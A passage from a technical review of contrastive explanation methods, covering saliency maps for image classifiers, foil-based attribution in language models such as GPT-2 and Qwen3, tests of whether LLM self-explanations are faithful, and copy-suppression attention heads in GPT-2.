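| Score-CAM | <0.0001 | <0.0001 | <0.0001 | 1 |
| CASE | <0.0001 | <0.0001 | <0.0001 | <0.0001 |

The five existing methods failed in 10 of 20 cases. All five passed on DenseNet, and they passed again when the researchers trained that network five times on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 categories. But the DenseNet result depends on the layer. The researchers had used the last convolutional layer, where fewer than 20 channels (feature maps) are active for a typical class. When they switched to the normalisation layer just before the classifier, where about 1,050 are active, only Score-CAM and CASE passed. Using that layer's results for DenseNet would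 raise the existing methods' failures to 14 of 20.

Williamson and colleagues conclude that the sparser layer contains more selective features. Another possible reason the maps differ between labels is that, drawn from so few channels, they leave out most of what the classifier uses.

The test can detect a method that ignores the label, but it cannot show that a method is right, because random maps would pass easily. Blank maps might pass too, and Williamson and colleagues note that Score-CAM sometimes highlighted nothing.

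### How CASE removes shared evidence

CASE first uses validation data to find the three labels that the network most often confuses with the target. It computes the gradient of the target's score, $\gamma_u$, and the average gradient of the three rivals, $\bar\gamma$, and then removes from the first whatever points in the same direction as the second:

$$\gamma_u^{\perp}=\gamma_u-\frac{\langle\gamma_u,\bar\gamma\rangle}{\lVert\bar\gamma\rVert^2}\,\bar\gamma$$

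From there it continues much like Grad-CAM, including the step that sets negative values to zero.

This is not the same as explaining a difference between scores. Suppose that each extra unit of fur raises the husky logit by 4 and the rivals' logits by 2 on average, while each extra unit of a certain muzzle shape raises the husky logit by 2 and does not affect the rivals' logits. Each feature then adds 2 to the husky's average lead. CASE keeps the muzzle but removes the fur, because the rivals' gradient points along the fur direction. If we lower the effect of fur on every logit by 2, the probabilities stay the same, but CASE keeps the fur. Such a shift can therefore change CASE's maps even though it cancels in a logit difference.

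The rivals also come from the network's usual mistakes, so they may not include the runner-up for a particular picture. The results were similar with one, three, five or ten rivals.

To measure faithfulness, Williamson and colleagues removed the brightest 5 percent of pixels and recorded how far the probability of the predicted label fell. On ConvNeXt, CASE caused a drop of 20.5 percentage points, significantly more than Ablation-CAM (17.0) and LayerCAM (16.9) but about the same as Score-CAM (20.6). On DenseNet and ResNet, no other method differed significantly from CASE. On VGG, LayerCAM (15.4) and Score-CAM (14.7) did significantly better than CASE (13.2). In their discussion, Williamson and colleagues write that Grad-CAM++ also beat CASE on VGG, but their table shows a smaller drop for Grad-CAM++ (10.2).

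So CASE makes maps more specific to a label without making them better at finding the pixels that most affect the label's probability. Williamson and colleagues think these two aims can conflict. Fur that supports both "husky" and "malamute" doesn't help decide between them, but it may still keep the probabilities of hundreds of other labels low.

### Comparing the labels' scores directly

Wang and Wang instead subtract the rival classes' maps from the target class's map, and they tested three weightings on images. The mean contrast treats all rivals equally, as in the first version of contrastive relevance propagation. The max contrast uses only the strongest rival, and the weighted contrast corresponds to explaining the softmax probability.

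On a classifier for 200 bird species, the mean contrast produced almost the same heatmaps as ordinary Grad-CAM, because the 199 other species largely cancelled one another out. The max contrast produced exactly opposite heatmaps for the top two labels and left out the third. In one picture, the bird's head supported the third choice, "shiny cowbird", more than the first, "groove-billed ani", and only the weighted contrast showed this.

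Wang and Wang then tested whether the maps predict how changes to a picture affect the classifier's output. They used five collections of closely related categories (birds, aircraft, food, flowers and cars) and left out pictures in which the runner-up label had a probability below 10 percent. For each of the top two labels, they kept only the regions that the map marked as supporting it, or only those marked as opposing it, and blurred or masked the rest. They omitted Grad-CAM's final step because it removes the opposing regions. They measured each label's share of the two labels' combined probability.

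Eriksson and colleagues later repeated this test on the birds. The table gives both sets of results for Grad-CAM with blurring, in percent.

| Label | Study | Before | Support kept, ordinary | Support kept, weighted | Opposition kept, ordinary | Opposition kept, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First choice | Wang and Wang | 71.0 | 75.2 | 84.5 | 44.0 | 24.8 |
| First choice | Eriksson and colleagues | 71.2 | 74.7 | 85.8 | 42.8 | 27.1 |
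| Runner-up | Wang and Wang | 29.0 | 40.6 | 77.6 | 41.8 | 13.7 |
| Runner-up | Eriksson and colleagues | 28.8 | 46.1 | 75.9 | 40.2 | 19.9 |

The difference is clearest for the runner-up label. Wang and Wang kept only the regions that ordinary Grad-CAM marked as opposing the runner-up and blurred the rest. This should have lowered the runner-up's share, but the share rose from 29.0 to 41.8 percent. Ordinary maps tend to mark the bird as support for both labels, so keeping the "opposing" regions usually blurs the bird and brings the two labels closer to an even split. With the weighted contrast, the share fell to 13.7 percent. The weighted contrast did better than the ordinary method in all 120 comparisons across the five collections.

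Given these results, dropping the negative values from a map of a single logit may do little harm, since they are a poor guide to what counted against the label. In a map that compares labels, the negative values are informative, and removing them discards half of the result.

### What the reproduction changed

Eriksson and colleagues confirmed the main results but had to correct the method first. In one of the original experiments, Wang and Wang changed every pixel slightly in the direction that a gradient indicated, to see which scores rose. Their published formula had errors in its limits and in how it counted the steps, and the changes were three times as large as they stated. They also didn't mention that their bird classifier used batch normalisation, which affects the results.

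With these corrections, the weighted and max contrasts raised the target's probability and the classifier's accuracy, while the ordinary gradient and the mean contrast raised the logit. This result supports comparing a label with its most likely alternatives but gives little reason to prefer the weighted contrast to the simpler max contrast.

The heatmaps did not match the published ones. Wang and Wang had reported that ordinary maps have much larger positive areas than negative ones, but Eriksson and colleagues found the reverse in every picture they selected. Grad-CAM's usual final step would have blanked out most of each picture.

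They also object that a map based on the probability will almost inevitably do better than one based on the logit if the test measures probability. This is a fair criticism of any claim that the weighted contrast is a better explanation in general. It matters less for explaining the classifier's choice, because the relative probability of the top two labels shows which is ahead, and a logit on its own does not.

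The advantage also shrinks when the classifier is confident. Eriksson and colleagues repeated the blurring test on pictures in which the runner-up's probability was below 10 percent and averaged about 1 percent. The first choice started at 98.5 percent. When they kept only its supporting regions, its probability was 98.1 percent with the ordinary map and 97.9 percent with the weighted one, so the two maps were about equally good at finding support for the label. When they kept only the opposing regions, it fell to 44.2 percent with the ordinary map and 35.1 percent with the weighted one, so the weighted map was still better at finding evidence against the label.

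The reproduction also covered a vision transformer, which divides a picture into patches and lets every patch influence every other from the first layer. Grad-CAM relies on each position deep in the network still corresponding to the same position in the picture. This need not hold in a transformer, and most of the maps made no sense, with or without a contrast.

Eriksson and colleagues had more success with attention rollout, which multiplies the network's attention weights layer by layer to trace information back to the original patches. On a picture of a plate of food that the network classified as either pad thai or rice, the maps highlighted the noodles for one label and the rice for the other, and the contrastive version was more detailed. On a picture with one dominant label and many weak ones, the contrast made little difference. These results come from a few selected pictures, with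 no blurring test like the one for the birds, so they show that the method can work on transformers but not how reliably.

### Naming the foil

The weighted contrast takes its rivals from the model's own probabilities, but a person may have a particular foil in mind. Prabhushankar, Kwon and colleagues (2020), in *Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks*, let the user name it. Their method asks how the network would have to change to give the foil as its answer, by computing the usual training loss as if the foil $Q$ were the correct label. For each logit, the gradient of that loss is

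$$\frac{\partial(-\log p_Q)}{\partial z_i}=p_i-\mathbf{1}[i=Q]$$

where the last term is 1 for the foil and 0 for every other label. If the network is almost certain of its answer $P$, this is close to +1 for $P$, −1 for $Q$ and 0 for the rest, so the method in effect explains the logit difference. If the network is less certain, other labels enter the comparison too, even though the user named only one.

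For a picture of a spoonbill, ordinary Grad-CAM highlighted the bird's body. When the foil was "flamingo", the contrastive method highlighted the neck, which is longer and S-shaped in flamingos. If the user names the network's own answer as the foil, the method shows what kept the network from being fully certain. In a picture of a bull mastiff and a cat, it highlighted the cat. Prabhushankar and colleagues present such examples without measuring how often the maps are faithful.

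A more recent method, *DiffCAM* (2025), compares the picture with a reference group of other pictures, which can be a whole class or any set the user chooses. If the group belongs to the same class as the picture, the map shows how the inputs differ rather than why one label scored higher than another.

### When two labels rest on the same pixels

These tests assume that maps for different labels should differ, which is not always true. If a dog in a photograph could be a husky or a malamute, both labels refer to the same part of the image, and a network may need to use the same eyes and muzzle to score both. In that case, identical maps would be correct, but the 50 percent threshold in the CASE test would count them as a failure. This could happen regularly, because a network's first and second choices are often very similar.

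Contrastive maps for different labels can also be the same. Prabhushankar and colleagues drew maps contrasting "bull mastiff" with each of the other 999 ImageNet labels. Most were the same, because the dog's face distinguishes it from objects such as golf balls and minibuses. The map shifted only for similar classes, such as "boxer", where it moved to the snout.

Identical maps for two labels may therefore be accurate, but they don't explain why the model chose one label over the other. In the husky, wolf and flute classifier, the dog's blue eyes added 1.5 to the husky score and subtracted 0.5 from the wolf score. A map that shows only where the influential pixels are would mark the eyes for both labels, although they raised one score and lowered the other. The same pixels may also raise both scores by different amounts, and a display that rescales each map to its own brightest point will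 hide the difference.

Comparing the scores fixes both problems, but the heatmap still doesn't show what matters about the region it highlights. A map for "husky rather than wolf" would highlight the eyes without showing whether their colour, shape or position mattered. In the spoonbill example, a reader has to know about flamingos to see what is special about the neck. Rudin's complaint that heatmaps show which part of an image a network uses, but not how it uses that part, also applies to contrastive heatmaps.

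### What deletion tests can show

Most of the evidence above comes from removing pixels and measuring how the model's output changes. Such tests are valuable because they change the image itself. If the wolf's share of the probability rises when the husky's eyes are blurred, the eyes were affecting the comparison. But the result depends on which score the researcher records. Removing evidence that two labels share can lower both logits and leave their relative probability unchanged. Gu and colleagues recorded one label's score, Williamson and colleagues recorded its probability, and Wang and Wang recorded its share of the probability split between it and one rival. A method could therefore rank first in one study and last in another without the studies contradicting each other.

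The result also depends on what replaces the missing pixels. A classifier needs a complete picture and no replacement is truly neutral, so Wang and Wang tried blurring, zeros and average colours. For the first choice on the aircraft pictures, keeping the supporting regions from one of their weighted maps gave a share of 80.8 percent with blurring and 74.2 percent with zeros. The comparison with ordinary maps had the same outcome with each replacement, which makes it more credible than any single figure.

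A patchwork of sharp and blurred regions is also unlike the photographs a network learned from, so the patchwork itself may cause some of the change in the network's scores. Deleting pixels cannot test evidence that consists of something missing from the picture. A successful test shows that a region matters, but not how the network uses it. Two networks could respond identically to blurred eyes, one because blue eyes raise the husky score and the other because they lower the wolf score. Telling them apart requires recording each logit separately.

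## Tests on language models

A language model chooses among far more outputs than an image classifier does. It also makes a new choice for every token, with its earlier choices now part of the input. Explaining a sentence therefore requires deciding which of these choices to explain and picking a foil from a huge vocabulary.

### One word, many questions

In the "barking" example from Yin and Neubig, "dog" stood out against the foil "crying" and "stop" against "walking". They also grouped foils that had similar explanations. For each of the most frequent words in every part of speech, they used 500 sentences to explain GPT-2's preference for that word over each of 10,000 foils. With "he" as the target, one group contained "she", "her" and "herself". With "black" as the target, one group was mostly colours and another was mostly nationalities and places, such as "Italian" and "California".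 Asking why GPT-2 preferred "black" therefore involves at least two questions, and a few well-chosen foils might represent thousands. However, the grouping method always returns groups, and the published ones are selected examples.

The same problem arises in translation. A model translating "I ordered a new vase and it arrived today" into French had to translate "it" as "il" or "elle". The ordinary explanation of "il" highlighted the English word "vase", which has no gender. The explanation of why the model chose "il" instead of "elle" also highlighted the French words "nouveau vase", where the adjective is masculine. *The Unheard Alternative* (2025) extends the approach to speech, using maps over a recording to show why a system translated "curious" with a feminine adjective instead of a masculine one.

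### Contrastive gradients and erasure

Yin and Neubig adapted three existing methods. Let $z_t$ be the logit of the token the model chose (the target) and $z_f$ the logit of the foil. Each input token $i$ enters the model as a list of numbers, its embedding $x_i$. The first two methods start from the gradient of the logit difference:

$$g_i^*=\nabla_{x_i}(z_t-z_f)$$

The contrastive gradient norm adds up the absolute values of the entries in $g_i^*$. It measures how sensitive the comparison is to the token, but not which side the token favours. Contrastive gradient × input multiplies each entry by the matching entry of $x_i$ and adds the products, which gives a signed score. The third method, contrastive erasure, sets the token's embedding to zero and measures how far the logit difference falls:

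$$S_i^*=\big(z_t(x)-z_f(x)\big)-\big(z_t(x_{\neg i})-z_f(x_{\neg i})\big)$$

where $x_{\neg i}$ is the input without token $i$. Suppose that erasing "from" lowers the logits of "barking" and "crying" by 5 each, while erasing "dog" lowers them by 3 and 1. Ordinary erasure ranks "from" first, with 5 against 3. Contrastive erasure gives "from" 0 and "dog" 2.

For erasure and gradient × input, the contrastive score is the target's ordinary score minus the foil's, so anyone with both ordinary explanations can compute it. This doesn't work for the gradient norm. The difference between the two ordinary norms is zero both when a token raises the two logits in the same way and when it pushes them in opposite directions with equal force. The contrastive norm is zero in the first case but large in the second.

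### Checking explanations against grammar

Yin and Neubig tested the methods on sentences for which they could say in advance what evidence should matter. The sentences came from BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs in which changing one word makes a grammatical sentence ungrammatical. In "Katherine can't help herself", the evidence for "herself" rather than "himself" is "Katherine". Yin and Neubig scored an explanation 1 if it ranked the evidence first, 1/2 if second, and so on.

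The table gives the average scores over 11 kinds of sentence for GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-Neo (2.7 billion). Random rankings average 0.57 for both models because the sentences have few words to rank.

| Method | GPT-2, ordinary | GPT-2, contrastive | GPT-Neo, ordinary | GPT-Neo, contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Gradient × input | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
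| Erasure | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.73 |

The contrastive versions have higher averages throughout, but most of the gains are modest. They did better in 41 of the 66 individual comparisons. On GPT-Neo, contrastive gradient × input did better in only 3 of 11.

The position of the evidence explains much of the pattern on GPT-2. In sentences like "Katherine can't help herself", the evidence comes about three tokens before the target, and ordinary gradient × input scored 0.47, well below the 0.72 of a random ranking. The contrastive version scored 0.79. In phrases like "this mouse", where the evidence comes right before the noun, the ordinary version scored 0.98 and the contrastive version 0.60 or less. But the ordinary method tends to highlight the word before the target, whatever it is. With an adjective in between, as in "those lucky guys", its score dropped to about 0.35, while the contrastive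 version scored between 0.45 and 0.48. The ordinary method's 0.98 is therefore probably due more to the position of the evidence than to any insight into the model.

These tests also assume that the model relies on the word a grammarian would cite. If GPT-2 picked "herself" for some other reason, a faithful explanation would get a low score. The results are good evidence that a foil helps isolate one linguistic distinction, but weaker evidence that the explanations are faithful. Yin and Neubig's experiment with human readers instead tested whether the explanations help people predict the model's output.

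### Two ways of following the difference inside the network

A year earlier, Jacovi and colleagues had made the comparison in the last layer of text classifiers. There, the logit difference between a fact and a foil depends on the final vector $h$ only through its component along $u=w_{\text{fact}}-w_{\text{foil}}$. Projecting $h$ onto $u$ keeps what separates the two labels and removes whatever supports them equally.

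One of their classifiers read short biographies and assigned one of 27 professions. They removed gender information from the vector, projected the result, and measured how much the fact's share of the two labels' combined probability changed. The change was largest for "paralegal" rather than "attorney", at 0.80 on a scale that runs to 1. The next largest was 0.23, for "professor" rather than "teacher". In the training data, 9 percent of the paralegals and 62 percent of the attorneys were men. An average over all the foils could have hidden how much the classifier relied on gender to distinguish paralegals from attorneys.

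They also masked names and pronouns in the biographies. When the classifier had chosen "attorney", this raised that label's share against "paralegal" by 0.2 percentage points on average, so the names and pronouns had, on balance, counted toward "paralegal". The method handles one foil at a time. In examples from another task, the ordinary explanation usually matched one of the contrastive ones, as if it had an unstated foil.

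Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*, traced logit differences through all the layers of a language model. A transformer adds its layers' outputs together, so one can divide a logit exactly into each layer's contribution. Tracing those contributions back to input words is harder, because the vector at each position soon mixes several words. Their method estimates each word's share of the vector. If "upon" makes up half of a vector that contributed 10 to a logit and a quarter of another that contributed 4, its estimated contribution is 5 + 1 = 6. Subtracting a word's contribution to the foil's logit from its contribution to the target's gives its contrastive score.

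For "A report about the Impressionists", GPT-2 small preferred "has" to "have" by 3.1 logits, and the method traced this mainly to "report", the head of the subject. Gradient and erasure methods missed the role of "report". But "has" had a probability of only 2.2 percent and "have" 0.1 percent, so this contrast explains the model's choice of verb form, not its choice among all possible next words. On grammatical tests like those for GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, the method consistently ranked the evidence higher than contrastive gradients and erasure did. It also revealed attention heads that lower the right answer's score.

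### Tracing failures on realistic benchmarks

Unlike grammatical pairs, a model's mistakes on a real task don't come with a foil. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for foils in 926 failures by small Qwen3 models, mostly the version with 0.6 billion parameters. For each failure, they tried to find the first token at which the model went wrong and a replacement that would have corrected the error. They then used AttnLRP, a form of layer-wise relevance propagation for transformers, to divide the logit difference between the wrong token and the replacement among the input tokens.

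They required that substituting the replacement for the wrong token lead back to a correct answer, and that the wrong token's logit exceed the replacement's by more than 1. They took the highest-ranked suitable token from the model's top ten. If there was none, they tried the top ten of a larger Qwen3 model, and if that also failed, they chose a token by hand. About a fifth of the failures met both requirements.

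| Benchmark | Task | Failures | Usable pairs | Average input, in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following instructions | 265 | 20.8% | 54 |
| GAIA2 | Acting as an agent with tools | 300 | 17.0% | 12,374 |
| MATH | Mathematics | 91 | 40.7% | 116 |
| EvalPlus | Writing code | 270 | 19.6% | 169 |

Tan and colleagues excluded about two thirds of the failures on IFEval and GAIA2, and more than a third on the other two benchmarks, because those failures had no suitable foil. On EvalPlus, they could not even identify the first wrong token in 43 percent of cases. Requiring a suitable foil makes the remaining comparisons clean, but it also selects failures that a single token could have prevented, and what works for them may not work for the rest.

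One IFEval prompt asked for a travel plan for Japan in a Shakespearean style, without any commas. Qwen3-0.6B began "In the land of thy golden halls" and then put a comma, which the correction replaced with "and". The explanation contrasts the mistaken comma with this correction, so a negative score means that a token pushed the model towards "and". The word "commas" in the instruction clearly had a negative score in Qwen3-4B, but not in the smallest model.

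The model erred in this case because evidence against the comma did not lower its score. A map of what raised the comma's score could not reveal this, however accurate, because it would omit an instruction that should have lowered the score but didn't. The comparison with the larger model helps show that something was missing.

Tan and colleagues call this pattern underweighting relevant tokens, and it was the most common one on all four benchmarks. They also found models overweighting irrelevant tokens, especially on EvalPlus and GAIA2. In one programming task, the code had to find the even digits between two numbers, $a$ and $b$, which could come in either order. It had to start counting from the smaller number, but the model started from $a$. An earlier "(a" in the prompt contributed heavily to this choice in Qwen3-0.6B and much less in Qwen3-8B.

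Humans judge whether a token is relevant, and two annotators at first agreed about the pattern in 39 percent of 18 IFEval cases and 58 percent of 12 EvalPlus cases. After discussing the definitions, they agreed on 83 percent of 24 EvalPlus cases.

### When the input map is not enough

Tan and colleagues judged that the map of input tokens was enough to reveal the cause in most usable cases outside MATH. For others, they built a graph of how the scores passed from layer to layer. In one case, Qwen3-0.6B had instructions to repeat the request and then give its answer, with names in double angle brackets. After repeating the request, it wrote "First", a word from the instructions, instead of opening the brackets. The input map showed substantial evidence for the brackets, but the logit for "First" was 5.25 higher.

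The graph shows that the evidence for the brackets more than doubled at layer 16 and overtook the evidence for "First". "First" then regained the lead with large gains at layers 18, 20 and 23, and the brackets' two gains, at layers 22 and 24, were too small to catch up. A list of what supported "First" would not show that the brackets had been ahead.

The graph left a substantial share of the failures on MATH unexplained. In one, the model had calculated that $1.0175^{20}$ is approximately 1.4 and continued with the digit 0, when the next digit should have been 1. Contrasting the 0 with the right foil, 1, doesn't help if the method is too coarse to follow the calculation. Tan and colleagues think that explaining such errors requires tracing individual neurons, because their graph adds up all the numbers in a vector.

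Larger Qwen3 models, run on the smallest model's IFEval failures, usually preferred the right token. The instructions clearly pushed them towards it, which they had not done in the smallest model. A similar shift occurred during training in the Olmo-3-7B-Think series. The biggest change came early in supervised fine-tuning, when the model learns from example answers, and the later reinforcement learning added little.

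Some of this is almost automatic, because the scores divide up a logit difference and must tend to shift towards the right token when that difference does. AttnLRP doesn't force the scores to add up exactly, but their overall trend still shows little more than that the model improved. The scores for separate parts of the prompt are more informative, since a model could have corrected its mistakes without the instructions having any more influence.

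### What the comparison of methods tested

In an appendix, Tan and colleagues compared AttnLRP with an older form of relevance propagation, CP-LRP, and with plain gradients. They masked the highest-scoring input tokens one at a time until the model no longer ranked the wrong token first. On 60 failures, this took an average of 1.7 tokens with AttnLRP, 2.0 with CP-LRP and 3.7 with gradients, which failed altogether in 3.3 percent of cases. In the comma example, the highest-scoring words included "Japan" and "Shakespearean" with gradients, and "not allowed" and "commas" with the other two methods.

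All three methods explained the same logit difference, so the test is evidence for relevance propagation over gradients but does not show whether contrastive explanations are better than ordinary ones. A fourth comparison, with AttnLRP applied to the wrong token's logit alone, was needed to show whether the foil made any difference. The test also counted a success whenever the model dropped the wrong token, even if it switched to another wrong one.

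### Who chooses the foil

Grammatical tests come with a foil, and users can name one, but for real failures someone has to construct the foil. Tan and colleagues needed four large language models and human annotators just to locate the mistakes. On MATH, at least two of the four models chose the same token in only 56 percent of cases, rising to 88 percent when tokens up to three places apart counted as agreement. An error of one token can matter a great deal because it changes both the decision being explained and its possible foils.

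To see how much depends on the foil, Tan and colleagues tried three other replacements in each of 12 cases. On average, 7.5 of the ten tokens that most favoured the mistake stayed in the top ten. People debugging a failure can therefore learn most of what favoured the mistake from any reasonable correction. This is compatible with the finding that "crying" and "walking" call for different explanations of "barking", because the replacements in each case were all attempts to fix the same error, whereas "crying" and "walking" raise different questions about the same word. The check covered only tokens that favoured the mistake, so we don't know whether the opposing evidence, which mattered most in the comma example, is equally stable.

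Comparing a single pair of tokens is poorly suited to explaining an error that builds up gradually. A model may use a slightly awkward method in the first line of a calculation, go wrong in the fifth and write the wrong digit in the tenth. Contrasting that digit with a foil explains only the last step, and replacing the digit may not fix the answer. Tan and colleagues suggest comparing phrases or whole steps of reasoning instead.

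One could compare two versions of an output by adding up the log-probabilities of all the tokens in each. But once the versions diverge, the model scores each later token in a different context, so this is no longer a comparison of two outputs for the same input. Part of the difference between the totals would come from what the model had already written in each version.

### The same scores, different questions

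Words the model has already generated can also dominate an explanation of its next word. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) gives the example of a model that translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". If the attribution covers every earlier token, "Le chien est" gets much of the credit for "noir", because it makes an adjective likely. If it covers only the prompt, most of the credit goes to "black". Both attributions are correct, but only the second shows which word the colour came from.

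Nguyen proposes that every attribution state five things: the score it explains, what it holds fixed, which output it concerns, how the model generates text, and which features can receive a share of that score. Choosing a foil changes the score being explained, but an explanation with an excellent foil can still leave the other four unclear.

Nguyen measured the effect on 120 factual questions with OLMoE, a model with about 7 billion parameters. The attribution method was integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one. When all tokens were eligible, the model's own earlier words received 29 percent of the attribution, the question 25 percent, the system prompt 10 percent, and formatting tokens the rest. If a summary contained an invented fact, someone reading such a map for it might conclude that the source document had nothing to do with it.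 Nguyen calls this the self-attribution fallacy.

Making the model's earlier words ineligible for credit also changed the ranking of the prompt tokens. The two rankings had a rank correlation of 0.63, where 1 would mean no change. But this second version omits any influence the prompt had through those earlier words. If the source document led the model to write a misleading phrase, and that phrase led to the invented fact, neither version traces the error back to the document, because the first credits the phrase and the second holds it fixed.

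The choice of score mattered just as much. Attributing a token's logit and attributing its log-probability produced rankings with a rank correlation of 0.57. The log-probability also depends on the logits of all the other tokens in the vocabulary, so this comparison comes closer to testing how including competing outputs changes an explanation than the one between AttnLRP and plain gradients.

It still doesn't show which order is better. Integrated gradients should add up to the total change in the score, but on this model they typically missed it by 47 percent, even with 200 steps along the path, so some of the disagreement between the orders may be numerical error. The rankings were still informative, since deleting tokens in the order they gave beat random deletion for 91 percent of the outputs.

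### Explanations that models write

Language models can also explain their answers in words, and a written explanation could mention evidence on both sides. In *Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations*, Patil (2025) tested whether DeepSeek-R1's explanations do this. The model classified film reviews, news stories and short descriptions of things such as albums and companies, and explained each answer. Patil trained simple linear classifiers on the same tasks and used them to find the five words in each text that most supported a label and the five that most opposed it. Patil then counted how many of those words appeared in the explanation.

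With logistic regression as the linear classifier, explanations of correct answers mentioned 53 percent of the supporting words and 15 percent of the opposing words in the news stories. The figures were 28 and 13 percent for the film reviews, and 52 and 12 percent for the short descriptions. When DeepSeek-R1 was wrong, its explanations mentioned fewer supporting words and more opposing ones. For the film reviews, the shares were nearly equal, at 21 and 20 percent.

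Explanations of wrong labels may seem to mention more opposing evidence because of how Patil sorted the words, rather than because the explanations express more doubt. Patil sorted the words by the label that the linear classifier predicted, which may differ from DeepSeek-R1's. Suppose a story about a football club's finances belongs under "Business", but DeepSeek-R1 labels it "Sports" because it mentions a striker. If the linear classifier predicts "Business", "striker" counts as an opposing word, although it was a reason for DeepSeek-R1's label. An explanation that cites only support for the wrong label would then seem to mention opposing evidence. Matching words also can't distinguish "despite the mention of a striker" from "because of it".

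The result for correct answers is easier to interpret, because the two models will usually have agreed. Explanations of these answers mostly leave out the opposing words, although those words can affect the model. On the news stories, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy was 85.4 percent when Patil removed random words and 87.7 percent when Patil removed the opposing ones. However, the linear classifiers only show what is predictive in the data, so we can't tell from them what DeepSeek-R1 relied on for any particular answer.

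A more direct test is to ask the model for a counterfactual. The model answers a question, rewrites the input so that its answer should change to a given alternative, and then answers the rewritten version. In an example from *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (2025), a model had to revise a problem about the weight of a care package so that the answer would be 25, but the correct answer to its revised problem was 22. The paper reports that models often did not give the intended answer to their own rewritten inputs, and that some models changed much more of the input than others.

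*LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) points out that the second answer has to come from a fresh conversation, because the first answer may influence the model if it is still in the context. That paper, too, concludes that the counterfactuals models write are unreliable explanations of the models' decisions.

Changing the answer is also too easy a test by itself, because a model could replace a glowing film review with a scathing one and change the label without showing which words had mattered. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) therefore measures whether the edit changes the model's own prediction, how close the new text stays to the original, and whether the edit affects the words that people marked as important. The first and third measures can conflict. If a model relies on a word that no person would consider relevant, an edit that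 changes only that word is a faithful counterfactual but scores zero for agreement with people.

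## Components that suppress outputs in language models

Attributing a decision to words in the prompt can show that a word counted against an answer, but not how the network processed it. Researchers studying the network's internal parts have found attention heads and neurons whose main effect is to lower an output's score. Some help the winning output by lowering a competing output's score, while others lower the winning output's own score. At first it was unclear why training would produce the second kind.

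### One sentence, step by step

In GPT-2 small, suppression is one part of the circuit that completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". Roughly, the circuit finds all the names, discards any name that occurs twice, and outputs the one that is left. Wang and colleagues tested the model on 100,000 sentences of this kind and found that the correct name scored higher than the repeated name in 99.3 percent of them, with an average difference of 3.56 logits.

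The model detects the repetition at the second "John". Duplicate Token heads attend from there to the first "John" and record its position. Induction heads add to the same signal. They normally continue repeated patterns, raising the score of "B" after "A B ... A", but here their output mainly marks the position of the first "John".

Four S-Inhibition heads carry this information to the final word, "to", where the model predicts the next token. On average, 51 percent of their attention goes to the second "John". They affect the logits mostly indirectly, by changing what the next group of heads, the Name Movers, attend to. One signal steers the Name Movers away from the name "John" wherever it occurs, and a stronger one steers them away from the position of the first "John", whatever name is there.

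The three Name Movers then copy a name to the output. On average, they give "Mary" 59 percent of their attention, but they would copy other names just as well. Wang and colleagues calculated what each head would write if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the top five predictions more than 95 percent of the time, compared with less than 20 percent for an average head. When the researchers replaced the S-Inhibition heads' signal with one from unrelated sentences, the Name Movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary".

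The two Negative Name Movers, head 7 in layer 10 (L10H7) and head 10 in layer 11 (L11H10), also attend to "Mary", but they lower its logit. Wang and colleagues speculated that this reduces the model's penalty when its answer is wrong.

If GPT-2 rules out "John" because the name is repeated, then repeating "Mary" as well should make it err more often. Wang and colleagues added a sentence about Mary, such as "Mary had a good day", before the one in which John hands something over. GPT-2 gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one in 23 percent of these passages, compared with 0.4 percent when the added sentence mentioned John instead. This fits their account of the circuit, although they had not studied how its heads behave when both names are repeated.

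### Whose score goes down

The Negative Name Movers work against the right answer, but similar heads in other models can help it. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) found such heads in the Pythia family of models. It classifies them with GPT-2's L10H7 because both lower the scores of repeated words that the model is already predicting. In GPT-2, that word is "Mary", the right answer. In Pythia, both names are already strong predictions when they reach the suppressing heads, which then lower the score of the name that occurs more often, "John".

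The same kind of attention head can promote the right answer in one model and suppress it in another. We can't tell which from the head's general behaviour, because it depends on what the rest of the network is predicting at that point.

### Copy suppression

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, studied L10H7 on ordinary web text instead of on one type of sentence. They describe its main effect in three steps, using the phrase "All's fair in love and war":

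1. After "All's fair in love and", earlier parts of the network predict "love", copying a word that has already appeared.
2. L10H7 detects this prediction and attends back to "love".
3. It lowers the logit of "love".

This makes "war" more probable without changing its own logit, so a list of what raised that logit would leave the head out.

To test the third step, McDougall and colleagues used the head's weights to calculate what it would do if it attended to a single token. For 84.70 percent of the tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary, the token itself was among the ten that the head suppressed most. The exceptions were often function words such as "of" and "the". On real text, when the head put at least 10 percent of its attention on a word, that word was among the ten most suppressed in 78.24 percent of cases. The head often suppresses related words too, such as "prison" in a passage about "prisons".

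A similar calculation tested the second step. For 95.72 percent of tokens, a prediction of the token drew the head's attention more strongly to that token than to any other.

McDougall and colleagues then removed everything the head did except copy suppression. The reduced head could attend only to the 5 percent of earlier words that the model was predicting most strongly, and could only lower the logits of those words. They measured how far this moved the model's output probabilities from the originals, and compared that with the change from replacing the head's entire direct contribution with its average. By this measure, the reduced head preserved 76.9 percent of the effect.

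That figure depends on the measure. When McDougall and colleagues measured the absolute change in the model's loss on each word, copy suppression explained only 45 percent. In a separate test, they calculated the head's attention solely from the words the model was predicting. This recovered 25 percent of the effect, or 61 percent after they included related words and fitted an adjustment for each token. The evidence that copy suppression is this head's main effect is strong, but the researchers acknowledge that they cannot say exactly when the head will act or how strongly.

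### Why a harmful-looking head can be useful

A head that suppresses copying looks harmful in the Mary and John sentence, because copying a name from earlier in the text gives the right answer there. In other texts, copying is often a mistake. One of the web texts reads "Millions of Adobe users picked easy-to-guess Adobe passwords". After the second "Adobe", the model was likely to predict "Adobe" again, and L10H7 lowered that probability.

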